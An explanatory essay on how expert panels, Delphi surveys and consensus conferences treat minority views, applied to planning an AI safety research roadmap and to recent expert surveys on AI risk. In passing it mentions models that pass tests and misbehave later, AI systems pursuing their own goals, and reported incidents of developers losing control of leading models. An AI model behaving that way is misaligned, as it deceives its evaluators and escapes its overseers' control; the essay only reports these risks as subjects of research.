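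A roadmap has to settle exactly that, and here disagreement can be useful. Suppose one approach to AI safety has a 60% chance of working and another has an independent 40% chance. If half the budget is enough to try each, funding both gives a 76% chance that at least one works. A panel that agreed to put everything into the favourite would have only a 60% chance. (If either approach needs the whole budget, splitting the money is a mistake.)

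Solomon's rule is harder to apply to AI safety than to geology, because nobody can count the catastrophes a research programme has prevented, and a new approach has no successes yet. In *The devil is in the (historical) details*, the historian Naomi Oreskes objects that perhaps no theory has ever met Solomon's standard for a proper consensus, not even plate tectonics, which Solomon treats as the ideal case. Oreskes adds that Solomon overlooks how political campaigners have used dissent to attack sound evidence.

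In *Pluralism* (1993), Nicholas Rescher argues more generally against demanding consensus. He denies that agreement is a sign of truth or that inquiry should end with it. He argues that people with different experience can reasonably reach different conclusions, and that they can still cooperate if they are willing to go along with a decision. Ten experts could back one research budget for ten different reasons. But they would still need a way to choose the budget, and a government would still want to know what it was being advised to do.

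### Why governments still want agreement

Policymakers often have to act on questions that ordinary research doesn't answer, such as which tests an AI company should run before releasing a model. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel, whose work Miller reviews, distinguish agreement within science from agreement where science meets policy. They think expert panels can contribute something new on policy questions and explain their reasoning. These benefits seem a better reason to seek agreement than the hope that it will reveal the truth. But governments may start to require a united front before acting. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn that this can silence legitimate dissent and set a standard that science can't meet.

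Public opinion is another reason. Dang cites a 2014 study by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, which found that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. Daily Kos' *Citing Climate Consensus Still Best Bet Against Doubt And Dismissal Study Finds* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing global warming. The average estimate of scientists' agreement rose from 61% to 80% among people doubtful about climate change, and from 53% to 68% among those who dismissed it. Daily Kos is a partisan website, and people who raised their estimates after reading the figure may not have changed their minds about the climate.

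Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, raised that problem in 2017 when he reanalysed an earlier experiment with a similar message. People who saw the message did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Telling people that scientists agree clearly changes what they think scientists believe, but its effect on their own beliefs is less certain.

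The 97% message also shows that some climate scientists disagree. An AI panel could publish a similar count for each of its claims. The panel would split eight to two in favor of public funding for detection research, which might reassure a minister, but five to five on making that research the largest item in the budget.

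## What does the Delphi method do to a minority view?

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method around 1950 because they thought meetings distorted expert advice. Brown (1968) describes these distortions in *Delphi Process*. A forceful member can dominate the discussion, people want the group's approval, and few like to abandon an opinion they have stated in public.

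Delphi's anonymous questionnaires should help anyone with an unpopular opinion, because they can state it without facing a senior colleague. But the same person then learns, perhaps several times, that most of the panel disagrees.

### The bombing experiment

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment that RAND had run about ten years earlier and kept secret. The organisers asked seven experts which American industries the Soviet Union should bomb to cut munitions output by a set amount, and how many atomic bombs this would take. The seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, and the organisers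 interviewed them after the first and third.

The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. The last ran from 167 to 360, a little over 2 to 1. (Brown puts the final ratio at about 3 to 1.)

The experts came much closer to agreeing on the number than on the plan. Brown reports that their choices of target remained quite distinct, and that only the steel industry appeared on every list. Someone who read only the final range could easily assume that all seven had roughly the same attack in mind. The narrower range also doesn't show that the estimates improved, because nobody ever learned the right answer.

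### Choosing the panel and writing the questions

A Delphi panel can leave out a minority view before anyone fills in a questionnaire. If 20% of AI safety researchers hold a view, a panel of ten chosen at random has an 11% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a panel of five has a 33% chance. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend between five and twenty experts with varied knowledge. Panels of that size can miss a whole school of thought, though they may be large enough for forecasting, since two experiments with groups of three to eleven people found no clear effect of size on performance.

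Organisers rarely choose panellists at random. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, suspects that they often recruit colleagues, acquaintances and people their acquaintances recommend, because this is quick. Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using the method, but he worked at RAND and had examined about 150 Delphi studies.

In the classical procedure, panellists first answer an open questionnaire about which issues matter, and the organisers turn their replies into a list for everyone to rate. Most later studies begin with a ready-made list instead, which may leave out a question such as whether to halt the development of more powerful AI.

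An open round helps, though the organisers still edit the replies. In an exercise published in 1975, participants proposed 77 objectives for a new transport link in an imaginary city. The organisers removed duplicates, left out statements that weren't strictly objectives and grouped the rest under nine goals. They then let the participants add anything missing, which seems a sensible precaution for a roadmap too.

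Vague wording can also hide a minority. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said yes when the question specified letting radicals hold meetings and express their views. An item such as "governments should support AI safety research" might win similarly broad approval from people who would fund very different things.

### First answers and feedback

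The experts answer independently only in the first round. Sackman describes a study of future home information services in which first estimates of the average value of a cashless transaction ranged from one cent to $100. He adds that most organisers don't publish the spread of first-round answers, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed at first.

Some of that disagreement may come from haste. Sackman timed himself as a panellist on a 207-item questionnaire and took 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per item. An expert who gives a research area two points out of nine that quickly may have a considered objection or may have misread the item. The organisers can't tell which unless they ask for reasons.

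Brown shows how this works with a forecast of the world's population in 2000. After the first round, the organisers report the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. The experts then give their reasons and may revise their estimates. Those with low estimates cite birth control and rising prosperity, for example, while those with high ones cite medical advances. In the third round the experts criticise one another's reasons, and in the fourth they see the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The organisers take the median of the final estimates as the group's answer.

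When a Delphi study shares the experts' arguments with the group, a minority view gets a real hearing. Many studies send back only an average, so a dissenting expert learns that others disagree but not why.

Even organisers who want reasons may not ask everyone for them. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts outside the interquartile range must defend their answers or reconsider them. If eight members of the AI panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and two put it at 40%, only the two would have to do so. If the panel split five to five, the interquartile range would run from 1% to 40%, so nobody would fall outside it or have to explain their answer. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from all panellists, partly because people who give the same forecast may have different reasons for it.

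### Why do the answers converge?

Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most RAND experiments a wide initial spread of answers narrowed with every round. The organisers of the transport exercise wanted to know how much of this narrowing the feedback itself caused, so they falsified some of the feedback.

The 21 participants rated the nine goals for importance on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers picked a goal on which the group seemed to agree, minimising construction and operating costs. They redrew the chart of answers so that the average lay far from the true one, and showed it to the participants without any arguments. In the second round, a number of participants moved towards the false average. The organisers then showed them the real second-round answers, and by the third round the ratings had returned to slightly below where they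 started.

This was a small test of a single item, and no comparison group saw the true chart. But in a later study with officers, the organisers gave each of two groups false statistics on fifteen of thirty statements and also largely succeeded in steering the answers to the values they wanted. Extra rounds strengthened the effect.

An older experiment that Sackman describes shows how easily a number can create agreement when people know little. In the 1930s, a researcher named McGregor asked people to predict the following year's membership of the US Communist Party, which then had about 35,000 members:

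| Information supplied | People | Middle half of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct past figures | 376 | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Past figures multiplied by five | 246 | 160,000 to 180,000 |

The same 246 people answered first without information and then with the false figures. Their second answers agreed far more closely, but on a number about five times too high. McGregor gave them supposed facts rather than other people's opinions, so the parallel with Delphi is imperfect. Experts should also be harder to mislead about their own subject, though nobody has past figures for AI catastrophes to check against.

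The people furthest from the group tend to move the most. In the transport exercise, participants were more likely to change a rating the further it was from the most common answer. Those who ended up close to the majority were less satisfied with the process and found it harder to exchange ideas through the feedback. The organisers worried that anonymity had made it easy for some to change their ratings while keeping their original opinions. Sackman suspects that by the third or fourth round, even diehards may give in to spare everyone another tedious questionnaire.

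*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) examines the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence. These are hard to separate in practice, because an expert may stand firm out of knowledge or temperament. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright conclude from a review of social psychology that some pressure towards consensus remains even when panellists are anonymous, and that panellists may read others' confidence as a sign of status when it is no guide to expertise. Rowe and Wright report mixed results on whether people who rate themselves as more expert really are. Whether a minority view survives the rounds may therefore depend on how stubborn or modest its holders are, rather than on how good the view is.

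Convergence isn't always a fault. *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process* (Lalumera, 2015) connects Delphi to a philosophical debate about what experts should do when an equally competent colleague disagrees. Some philosophers say they may keep their belief, others that they should suspend judgment, and others that they should move towards the colleague's position under certain conditions. On the last view, an expert who shifts after seeing the group's answers may be responding sensibly to evidence.

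Panellists give a mixture of reasons for changing their scores. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) analysed 2,298 such reasons from participants in three surveys. The most common was having had time to reflect, with 482 mentions. Another 424 involved thinking about the question from other people's point of view, and participants attributed 291 of these to seeing others' scores. People may not recognise or admit that they are conforming, so these figures probably understate conformity.

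### More accurate, or only closer together?

Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, ask whether the rounds improve forecasts or simply induce consensus. Arithmetic shows that they can do the second without the first. Suppose each member of the evenly split AI panel moves halfway towards the mean of 20.5% between rounds:

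| Round | Five experts | Other five experts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 30.3% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 25.4% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 22.9% | 20.5% |

The gap between the camps falls from 39 percentage points to about 5, but the group's mean estimate is exactly as accurate as before. Delphi rounds improve the mean only if the people who are more wrong move further than the others.

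RAND tested this in 1964 with questions whose answers were in an almanac. Brown describes one group that answered four times with feedback and a control group that answered twice without it. The group with feedback agreed more closely, but by the second round its median answers were no more accurate than the control group's. The control group's answers also converged, so some of the movement came from thinking again.

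Rowe and Wright found better results for Delphi in the wider literature. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of independent answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and not substantially different in two. Only five of the twelve reported statistically significant gains, and two of those five may have used the same data. Delphi also did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two, with mixed results in another. The evidence suggests that a forecasting panel should usually prefer Delphi to an open discussion.

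Sackman is less impressed. He objects that one frequently cited study compared Delphi with meetings that had no chair and a fixed time limit for each topic, which would handicap any committee. He also recalls a Delphi on the 1952 US presidential election in which seven panellists converged after four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

The kind of feedback seems to matter. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared panellists who saw the group's averages, those who saw only other people's reasons, and those who answered again without feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their accuracy improved the most because the changes they did make tended to be towards the truth. This is encouraging for a minority view, because showing arguments instead of averages protects dissenters from needless pressure and gives them a better chance of persuading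 the others.

But these studies all use questions with known answers. A rating of how important interpretability research is has no known answer to check it against, since it partly expresses what the expert values. When such ratings converge, the panel may lose its disagreement without becoming more accurate.

### Stopping and counting

Somebody has to decide when the rounds end and what counts as agreement. In a 2014 review of 100 Delphi studies by Ivan Diamond and colleagues, 98 were meant to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a minimum percentage of matching answers, which ranged from 50% to 97%, with a median of 75%.

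Because the threshold for consensus can vary so widely, the same answers may or may not count as consensus. Eight of the ten AI experts would accept public funding for research on detecting models that pass tests and misbehave later. That is consensus at a threshold of 75%, but not at 90%. A report that lists only the agreed items may therefore leave out the two objectors at the lower threshold and the whole item at the higher one. The five-to-five split on making this research the largest item in the budget would fail at either threshold, although it is the result a funder most needs to see.

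Drop-out can lift an item above the consensus threshold without anyone changing their mind. If the threshold is 75%, a claim supported by seven of ten experts fails. If one of the three opponents stops answering, seven of nine support it, or 78%, and it passes. Rowe and Wright cite 1984 work by Michal Bardecki on how panellists drop out after each round. Bardecki reported that those with more extreme views were more likely to leave. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of people who left and people who stayed.

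The transport researchers proposed stopping when the answers are stable, whether or not they agree. They compared the charts from successive rounds, where n₁ to n₉ are the numbers of people choosing each rating before and n₁′ to n₉′ the numbers afterwards:

change = (|n₁′ − n₁| + |n₂′ − n₂| + … + |n₉′ − n₉|) ÷ (2 × number of people)

The total change is divided by 2 because one person's move alters two columns. For the goal of safe operation, the columns changed by 12 in total between the first two rounds, which equals six moves among 21 people, or 29%. Between the next two rounds, two people moved, or 10%. The researchers treated anything under 15% as stable, because about 15% of the people who already gave the most common answer moved anyway.

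Under this rule, an AI panel that stays split five to five is finished, and the organisers can report two camps. Rowe and Wright similarly warn against adding rounds to force a consensus on people who have good grounds to differ. The rule doesn't help a minority that gave way in the second round, and it doesn't detect two people swapping positions. It also doesn't set the number of rounds. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) reports a six-round experiment in which groups became stable only after the fourth round, while Rowe and Wright think three are generally enough.

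### Designs that keep the disagreement

The British Psychological Society's *The Delphi method* advises organisers to decide first whether they want to measure the diversity of opinion or steer a group towards consensus. Murray Turoff designed the policy Delphi around 1970 to measure diversity. Its organisers look for the strongest opposing positions on a policy question and ask panellists to rate each option's desirability and feasibility separately. Panellists also rate how important each argument is and how confident they are in it. The ratings might show that two experts who both reject a pause in AI development do so for different reasons, one because they think it undesirable and the other because they think it impossible to enforce. A policy Delphi sets out the competing positions, but a government still has to choose among them.

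Doctors often use a related procedure, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, to judge when a treatment is suitable. Panellists rate each use of the treatment from 1 to 9, meet to discuss the ratings, and then rate again privately. The chair doesn't push them to agree. If the final ratings for a use differ too much, the organisers classify its suitability as uncertain, whatever the median is.

They can measure this with a disagreement index. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and divides it by a limit:

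limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the midpoint between those percentiles from 5)

An index above 1 means disagreement. Suppose ten of twenty experts rate detection research a 2 and the other ten rate it an 8. The percentiles, 2 and 8, are 6 apart with a midpoint of 5, so the limit is 2.35 and the index is about 2.6. The organisers would flag the item. But if five experts give it a 2 and fifteen give it an 8, both percentiles are 8 and the index is zero, the same as if all twenty had agreed. The index detects a divided panel but misses a minority of a quarter, so it can't replace a chart of all the answers.

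A chart still doesn't show who disagreed. In 1956 James Neel wanted the panel to dissociate him by name from its figures, which Delphi's anonymity would have prevented. Anonymity also means, as Sackman complains, that no expert has to answer for the result. Organisers could keep the answers anonymous during the rounds and then let dissenters sign a statement in the report.

Reporting rules have become stricter. Under ACCORD, a 35-item guideline from 2024 for consensus methods in biomedicine, organisers should state and justify their definition of consensus, give the number of panellists and the response rate at each step, and list the items they changed or removed, with the reasons. They should also report whether panellists could explain their answers. A reader of an AI roadmap could use this information to spot a convenient consensus threshold or a shrinking panel. But organisers could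 report all of this without publishing any dissenter's argument.

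## What did AI experts agree on when they rated risks and research areas?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study of how much harm AI might do by 2030. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks from an existing catalogue, ranging from discrimination and scams to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts estimated harm only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of potential raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

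Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the answers and could read one another's written reasons in full, which is better feedback than many Delphi panels get. Some changed their minds. After reading the comments, one expert changed the rating for schools from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to failures among interacting AI systems. Another, who thought false information threatens every kind of organisation, kept their rating and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

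### The chance of a catastrophe

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes no new precautions specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

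| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Mean chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

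Under business as usual, the mean chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks: three of those in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It was at least 5% for all 24.

The order within the table means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The severity score can also hide the chance of catastrophe, which is what a funder most wants to know. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is an average of the five severity levels, weighted by their probabilities. An expert who is certain of "substantial" harm (level 3) therefore produces a score of 3, and so does one who gives negligible harm (level 1) and catastrophic harm (level 5) a 50% chance each. AI systems pursuing their own goals had about a 17% mean chance of catastrophe, well above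 the figure for false information, but they didn't make the top five.

The means conceal a wide spread. For weapons and cyberattacks, Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% around the mean of 21.0%. A hurried reader could take this for the range of expert opinion, but it only describes how precisely the survey measured the mean. If all 84 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk answered, the interval implies roughly this standard deviation among them:

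(27.5 − 15.1) ÷ (2 × 1.96) × √84 ≈ 29 percentage points

Estimates can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests many low answers and some very high ones. For example, 55 experts at 0% and 29 at 61% would produce about the same mean and standard deviation. In the written comments, one expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, while the panel's mean was about 14%.

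The organisers didn't apply a consensus threshold to these estimates because they thought the usual thresholds didn't suit probability distributions. They acknowledge that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, leads with the figure of 18 out of 24 risks and omits that warning.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. One expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already do catastrophic damage, using a threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. By that measure, a catastrophe is almost certain even if nobody dies. An expert who pictured a single attack killing a million people would give a much lower probability. Financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe because MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told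 experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. Another panellist pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each losing a year's work would count as catastrophic, even in a flourishing society.

Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that experts may have focused on the type easiest to quantify. They say they needed a single scale to compare very different risks. A single scale is reasonable for a rough ranking, but it means "a 10% chance of catastrophe" covers outcomes that call for quite different research.

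### What counted as consensus

Experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. For these ratings, the organisers did set a consensus threshold. According to their methods section, at least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. The second figure is 50% in a supplement, and only the 90% test appears in the chart notes.

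Imagine that 100 experts rate how responsible AI developers are for some risk. Sixty-one answer 5 ("primarily responsible"), 29 answer 4 and 10 answer 1 ("not at all responsible"). The median is 5, exactly 90 answers are within a point of it, and 61 match it. This is consensus under all three versions of the rule, although a tenth of the panel chose the opposite end of the scale. Other sets of answers pass some versions and fail others:

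| Answers from 100 experts | Over 60% on the median | Over 50% on the median | 90% test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 fives, 29 fours, 10 ones | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| 55 fives, 35 fours, 10 ones | No consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| 33 fives, 34 fours, 33 threes | No consensus | No consensus | Consensus |

The full rule is strict for a Delphi study, since the typical threshold in Diamond's review was 75% agreement. Agreement among 90 of 100 experts can fairly be called a consensus. But the label would be the same whether the other ten answered 1 or 3, so it doesn't distinguish mild doubt from outright rejection.

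The panel generally rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for AI risks. One expert rejected this outright for fraud and scams, and kept these bodies at "minimally responsible". The expert commented that judges aren't responsible for the crimes that come before them, and that the role of governance bodies is to make other people deal with the problem. This objection is mainly about the meaning of "responsible", which the survey defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. Without the comment, the low rating would look like a belief that regulators matter little.

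Experts agreed most at the top of the scale. When rating how vulnerable a group was, they reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A median in the middle can come from a divided panel, as the invented ten-expert panel's median of 20.5% did. The paper's main charts of vulnerability and responsibility show medians, so its readers see less of the disagreement than the panellists did. The team says it has made all the data public, which would let readers draw their own histograms.

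The authors think disagreement about vulnerability is largely about facts, while disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, such as how much blame a company deserves for supplying the computing power behind someone else's harmful system. They suggest adversarial collaboration for disputes that the Delphi rounds left open.

The experts agreed least when they all chose from the whole list. Asked for the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation. If they had picked three of the 24 risks at random, 12.5% would have named each risk on average, so the most popular choice was only about twice as common as chance would predict.

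A supplement includes three to five comments on each risk, which gives dissenters more room than many Delphi reports do. But the organisers chose comments partly because they reflected a pattern across several experts, so a lone expert with a good argument was less likely to be quoted. The comments have no names or identifying codes. Many panellists are named among the paper's 188 authors, and the paper ends with a call for urgent action, but the author list doesn't show how any of them rated a risk.

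### A question that didn't fit the form

AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed or deserve rights, was one of the 24 risks. None of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale was harm to an AI system. The organisers told experts to rate AI welfare using the column on human and civil rights, adjusting it "where appropriate". The lists of vulnerable groups and industries contained only people and human institutions.

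As a result, the experts answered different questions. One thought there was a more than 99.999% chance that the risk amounts to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Another doubted that current systems have any welfare and worried that people who believe they do would make bad decisions. When experts rated who is responsible, they disagreed about whether the harm fell on AI systems or on humans.

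Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of the main charts, put the ratings in the supplement, and warned readers not to read the low scores as meaning that the subject is unimportant. This was sensible and unusually candid, since researchers normally drop such a subject from a questionnaire before anyone rates it. But the headline claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues also think they probably undercounted harm to animals, for the same reason.

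### Who gave the ratings?

People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a long survey about its dangers. The organisers emailed 826 experts who were in their own database or had been recommended by other participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. To qualify, they needed either two years of relevant work or three substantive publications or similar contributions.

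The panel was fairly independent of the leading AI companies, which employed only 9 of the 227 people who gave an employer. About two thirds of those 227 worked at universities or other research organisations. The panel was less varied geographically, with 79% from Europe or North America.

Having experts rate only their own field could also bias the ratings. Specialists know more about their subject, but many chose it because it alarmed them. Each risk had a different group of raters, so a risk may rank higher because its specialists are more pessimistic. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone saw the full list, and there the risks ranked in a different order. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. But people choosing from the full list may have picked whatever had been in the news.

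The authors accept most of this. They acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually concerned, that specialists may worry even more about their own subjects, and that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They respond that generalist forecasters don't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They add that their averages are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, but this is weak reassurance, since 2% and 20% are an order of magnitude apart. Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though one of them counted only disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people.

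### From dangers to research

Even an accurate ranking of risks doesn't show where research would help most. If $10 million of research could reduce one risk from 20% to 19% and another from 10% to 7%, the money would do more good if spent on the smaller risk. Saeri and colleagues state that they didn't ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk is. They also argue that some of the worst risks, including power centralisation, need remedies such as competition policy, which technical research can't replace.

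How much a risk fell between the two scenarios may not show how tractable it is. The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, for instance, fell by more than half with mitigations, but according to the paper, larger risks had more room to fall. The experts also saw only a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so each may have imagined a different set of policies.

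In *Expert Survey*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate research areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance (how likely the research was to reduce harm significantly) and on tractability (whether $10 million could bring significant progress). A shorter account, also titled *Expert Survey*, lists some of the most promising areas: testing models for specific dangerous abilities such as deception and cyberattacks, understanding how new abilities emerge as models grow, and overseeing AI agents.

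These questions are much closer to what a funder needs to know. As in a policy Delphi, separate scores let a reader distinguish experts who think an area is unimportant from those who think it is hopeless. Fixing the sum at $10 million also means that every expert considers the same budget.

But the ratings are thinly spread, because the organisers encouraged people to rate only areas they had expertise in. If each expert had rated 20 areas, an average area would have had about ten raters, and one of them switching from 5 to 1 would lower its mean by 0.4 points. The ratings also have a bias that more raters wouldn't fix. Researchers who consider an area a dead end usually work on something else, so they may not rate it. The averages could therefore miss a minority view that a popular area is a waste of money.

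The most important projects may not be the most cost-effective. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the AI security company Irregular, ranks its priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective are basic shared tools, such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important tend to need government action, large partnerships or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. If a roadmap merged the two rankings, funders would not see that they have to choose between importance and cost-effectiveness themselves.

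Such ratings also go out of date quickly. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 national security experts about the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST's announcement of the results, a spokesperson noted that developers had lost control of leading models in several incidents since the survey closed, and that these incidents would surely have influenced the answers. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025 and the survey of research areas is older, so anyone who bases a roadmap on either should plan to ask the experts again.

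## What does a consensus statement record?

Readers of a Delphi survey can search its numbers for disagreement that the headline leaves out, but a consensus statement gives them only a text and a list of names. They have to use these, and whatever they can learn about the drafting, to judge how many of the people listed believe the text. Organizers in medicine have tried to make that judgment easier by giving the writing to people who had taken no side.

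### A panel with no stake in the dispute

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran conferences on disputed medical questions. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* describes the conferences' later procedure. NIH chose topics that mattered for public health, had enough evidence to answer the conference's questions, and were controversial or showed a gap between research and practice. A separate research centre reviewed the evidence, and the panel received the review about six weeks before it met.

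Each panel had 12 to 16 unpaid members, including doctors, statisticians and people from outside medicine such as ethicists and lawyers. Nobody could join who had a financial or career interest in the topic, had published on it or had stated an opinion about it in public. The panel then worked to a tight timetable:

- **First day and a half.** About 21 speakers presented evidence, and the speakers, panellists and public discussed it openly. Three speakers covered the evidence review. The other 18 were experts on the topic, often with strong opinions, and the organisers tried to include every side.
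- **Second afternoon and evening.** The panel drafted its statement.
- **Third morning.** The panel presented the draft, heard comments from the audience, revised the text in a closed session and took questions from reporters.
- **Next six weeks.** The panel could make the wording clearer and correct factual errors, but it could not change its findings.

The experts who disagreed therefore spoke at the conference but did not write the statement. They did not have to sign a text they doubted, and they could not bargain over its wording in the weeks afterwards. The 1956 genetics panel had no such protection when James Crow objected to the wide range in its draft. Under NIH's rule, removing a range from a published draft would have counted as a change to the findings.

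The timetable also left the panel little time to explain any split among its members, since it had one afternoon and evening to write the statement. The finished text, which NIH called a "snapshot in time", recorded what a dozen or so outsiders had concluded by the third day. It didn't show how many of the 18 expert speakers agreed.

### Did the conferences settle anything?

Miriam Solomon argues that NIH conferences rarely resolved a controversy. Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, restates her argument as a dilemma. A conference can't bring about agreement if researchers already agree or if the evidence is still too contentious. It can help only in the short period after the evidence has become strong enough for agreement and before researchers have noticed.

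One of Solomon's examples is the 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. By then large trials had tested antibiotics against ulcers, and leading researchers had accepted the treatment. Solomon also quotes John Ferguson, who directed the programme for many years and wrote in 1993 that organisers often knew the likely outcome and used the conference to inform doctors. In *Miriam Solomon's Making Medical Knowledge*, Wilde reports a related criticism from Solomon's 2015 book, that once panels began to receive a review of the evidence in advance, the review seemed to determine their conclusions.

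Solomon still regards the conferences as an effective way to spread findings to professional bodies, drug companies and insurers. A busy doctor who hasn't read the trials may change a prescription because a neutral panel recommends the change, so a statement can do some good even if the panel discovered nothing.

Kosolosky and Van Bouwel think the conferences did more than this. In *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, they object that Solomon relies on two of NIH's more than 157 conferences without showing that they were typical. They also point to breast cancer screening. A Danish conference in 1983 did not recommend general screening, even for women over 50, and so differed from NIH's 1977 conference. That difference is hard to explain if such conferences merely announced what researchers already believed.

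Solomon's answer is that countries have different resources and values. British doctors, for example, don't routinely offer elderly women mammograms, because mammograms aren't cost-effective at that age. Cost carries less weight in the United States. This seems right, but it means a consensus statement on screening partly records what a country is willing to pay for.

In the 1994 ulcer statement, the panel also warned that widespread use of antibiotics could make bacteria resistant, and it found too little evidence to recommend treating infected people without ulcers. Both points are useful to a doctor, and experts excited about a new cure might have given them less space.

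Stegenga looks for a general way to judge such conferences. The obvious test is whether their conclusions are true, but a conference exists to weigh all the available evidence, so anyone checking its conclusion would need still more evidence, which would also need weighing. He therefore proposes three more modest criteria:

- **Inclusivity.** The conference considers all the relevant evidence available.
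- **Evidential complexity.** It judges the evidence in several ways, such as by the quality of each study, its relevance and its fit with other findings.
- **Constraint.** It narrows the range of views that the experts hold.

A conference could achieve constraint by adopting the opinion of its oldest participant, so constraint is worth little without inclusivity and evidential complexity. Stegenga thinks conferences do well on those two but often fail on constraint. In 2006, for example, the Public Health Agency of Canada brought specialists together for two days to settle how influenza spreads. Many infectious-disease doctors thought it spread mainly by touch and cited their clinical experience. Occupational health experts and some virologists took airborne spread more seriously, citing mathematical models, animal experiments and outbreaks on aeroplanes. The specialists left without agreeing,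 and similar conferences in the United States, in Britain and at the World Health Organization also failed to settle the matter.

Stegenga's other example is the 1956 genetics panel, whose members' estimates still differed by more than a factor of 1,000. Yet in their published report they claimed "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". So a conference can publish a consensus without achieving any constraint. To tell whether it achieved any, readers would need to know what the experts thought before and after the meeting, and NIH's procedure had no step for recording either.

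### What a signature shows

Some consensus statements do without a conference altogether. Their organisers write a sentence or two, ask people to sign and publish the names.

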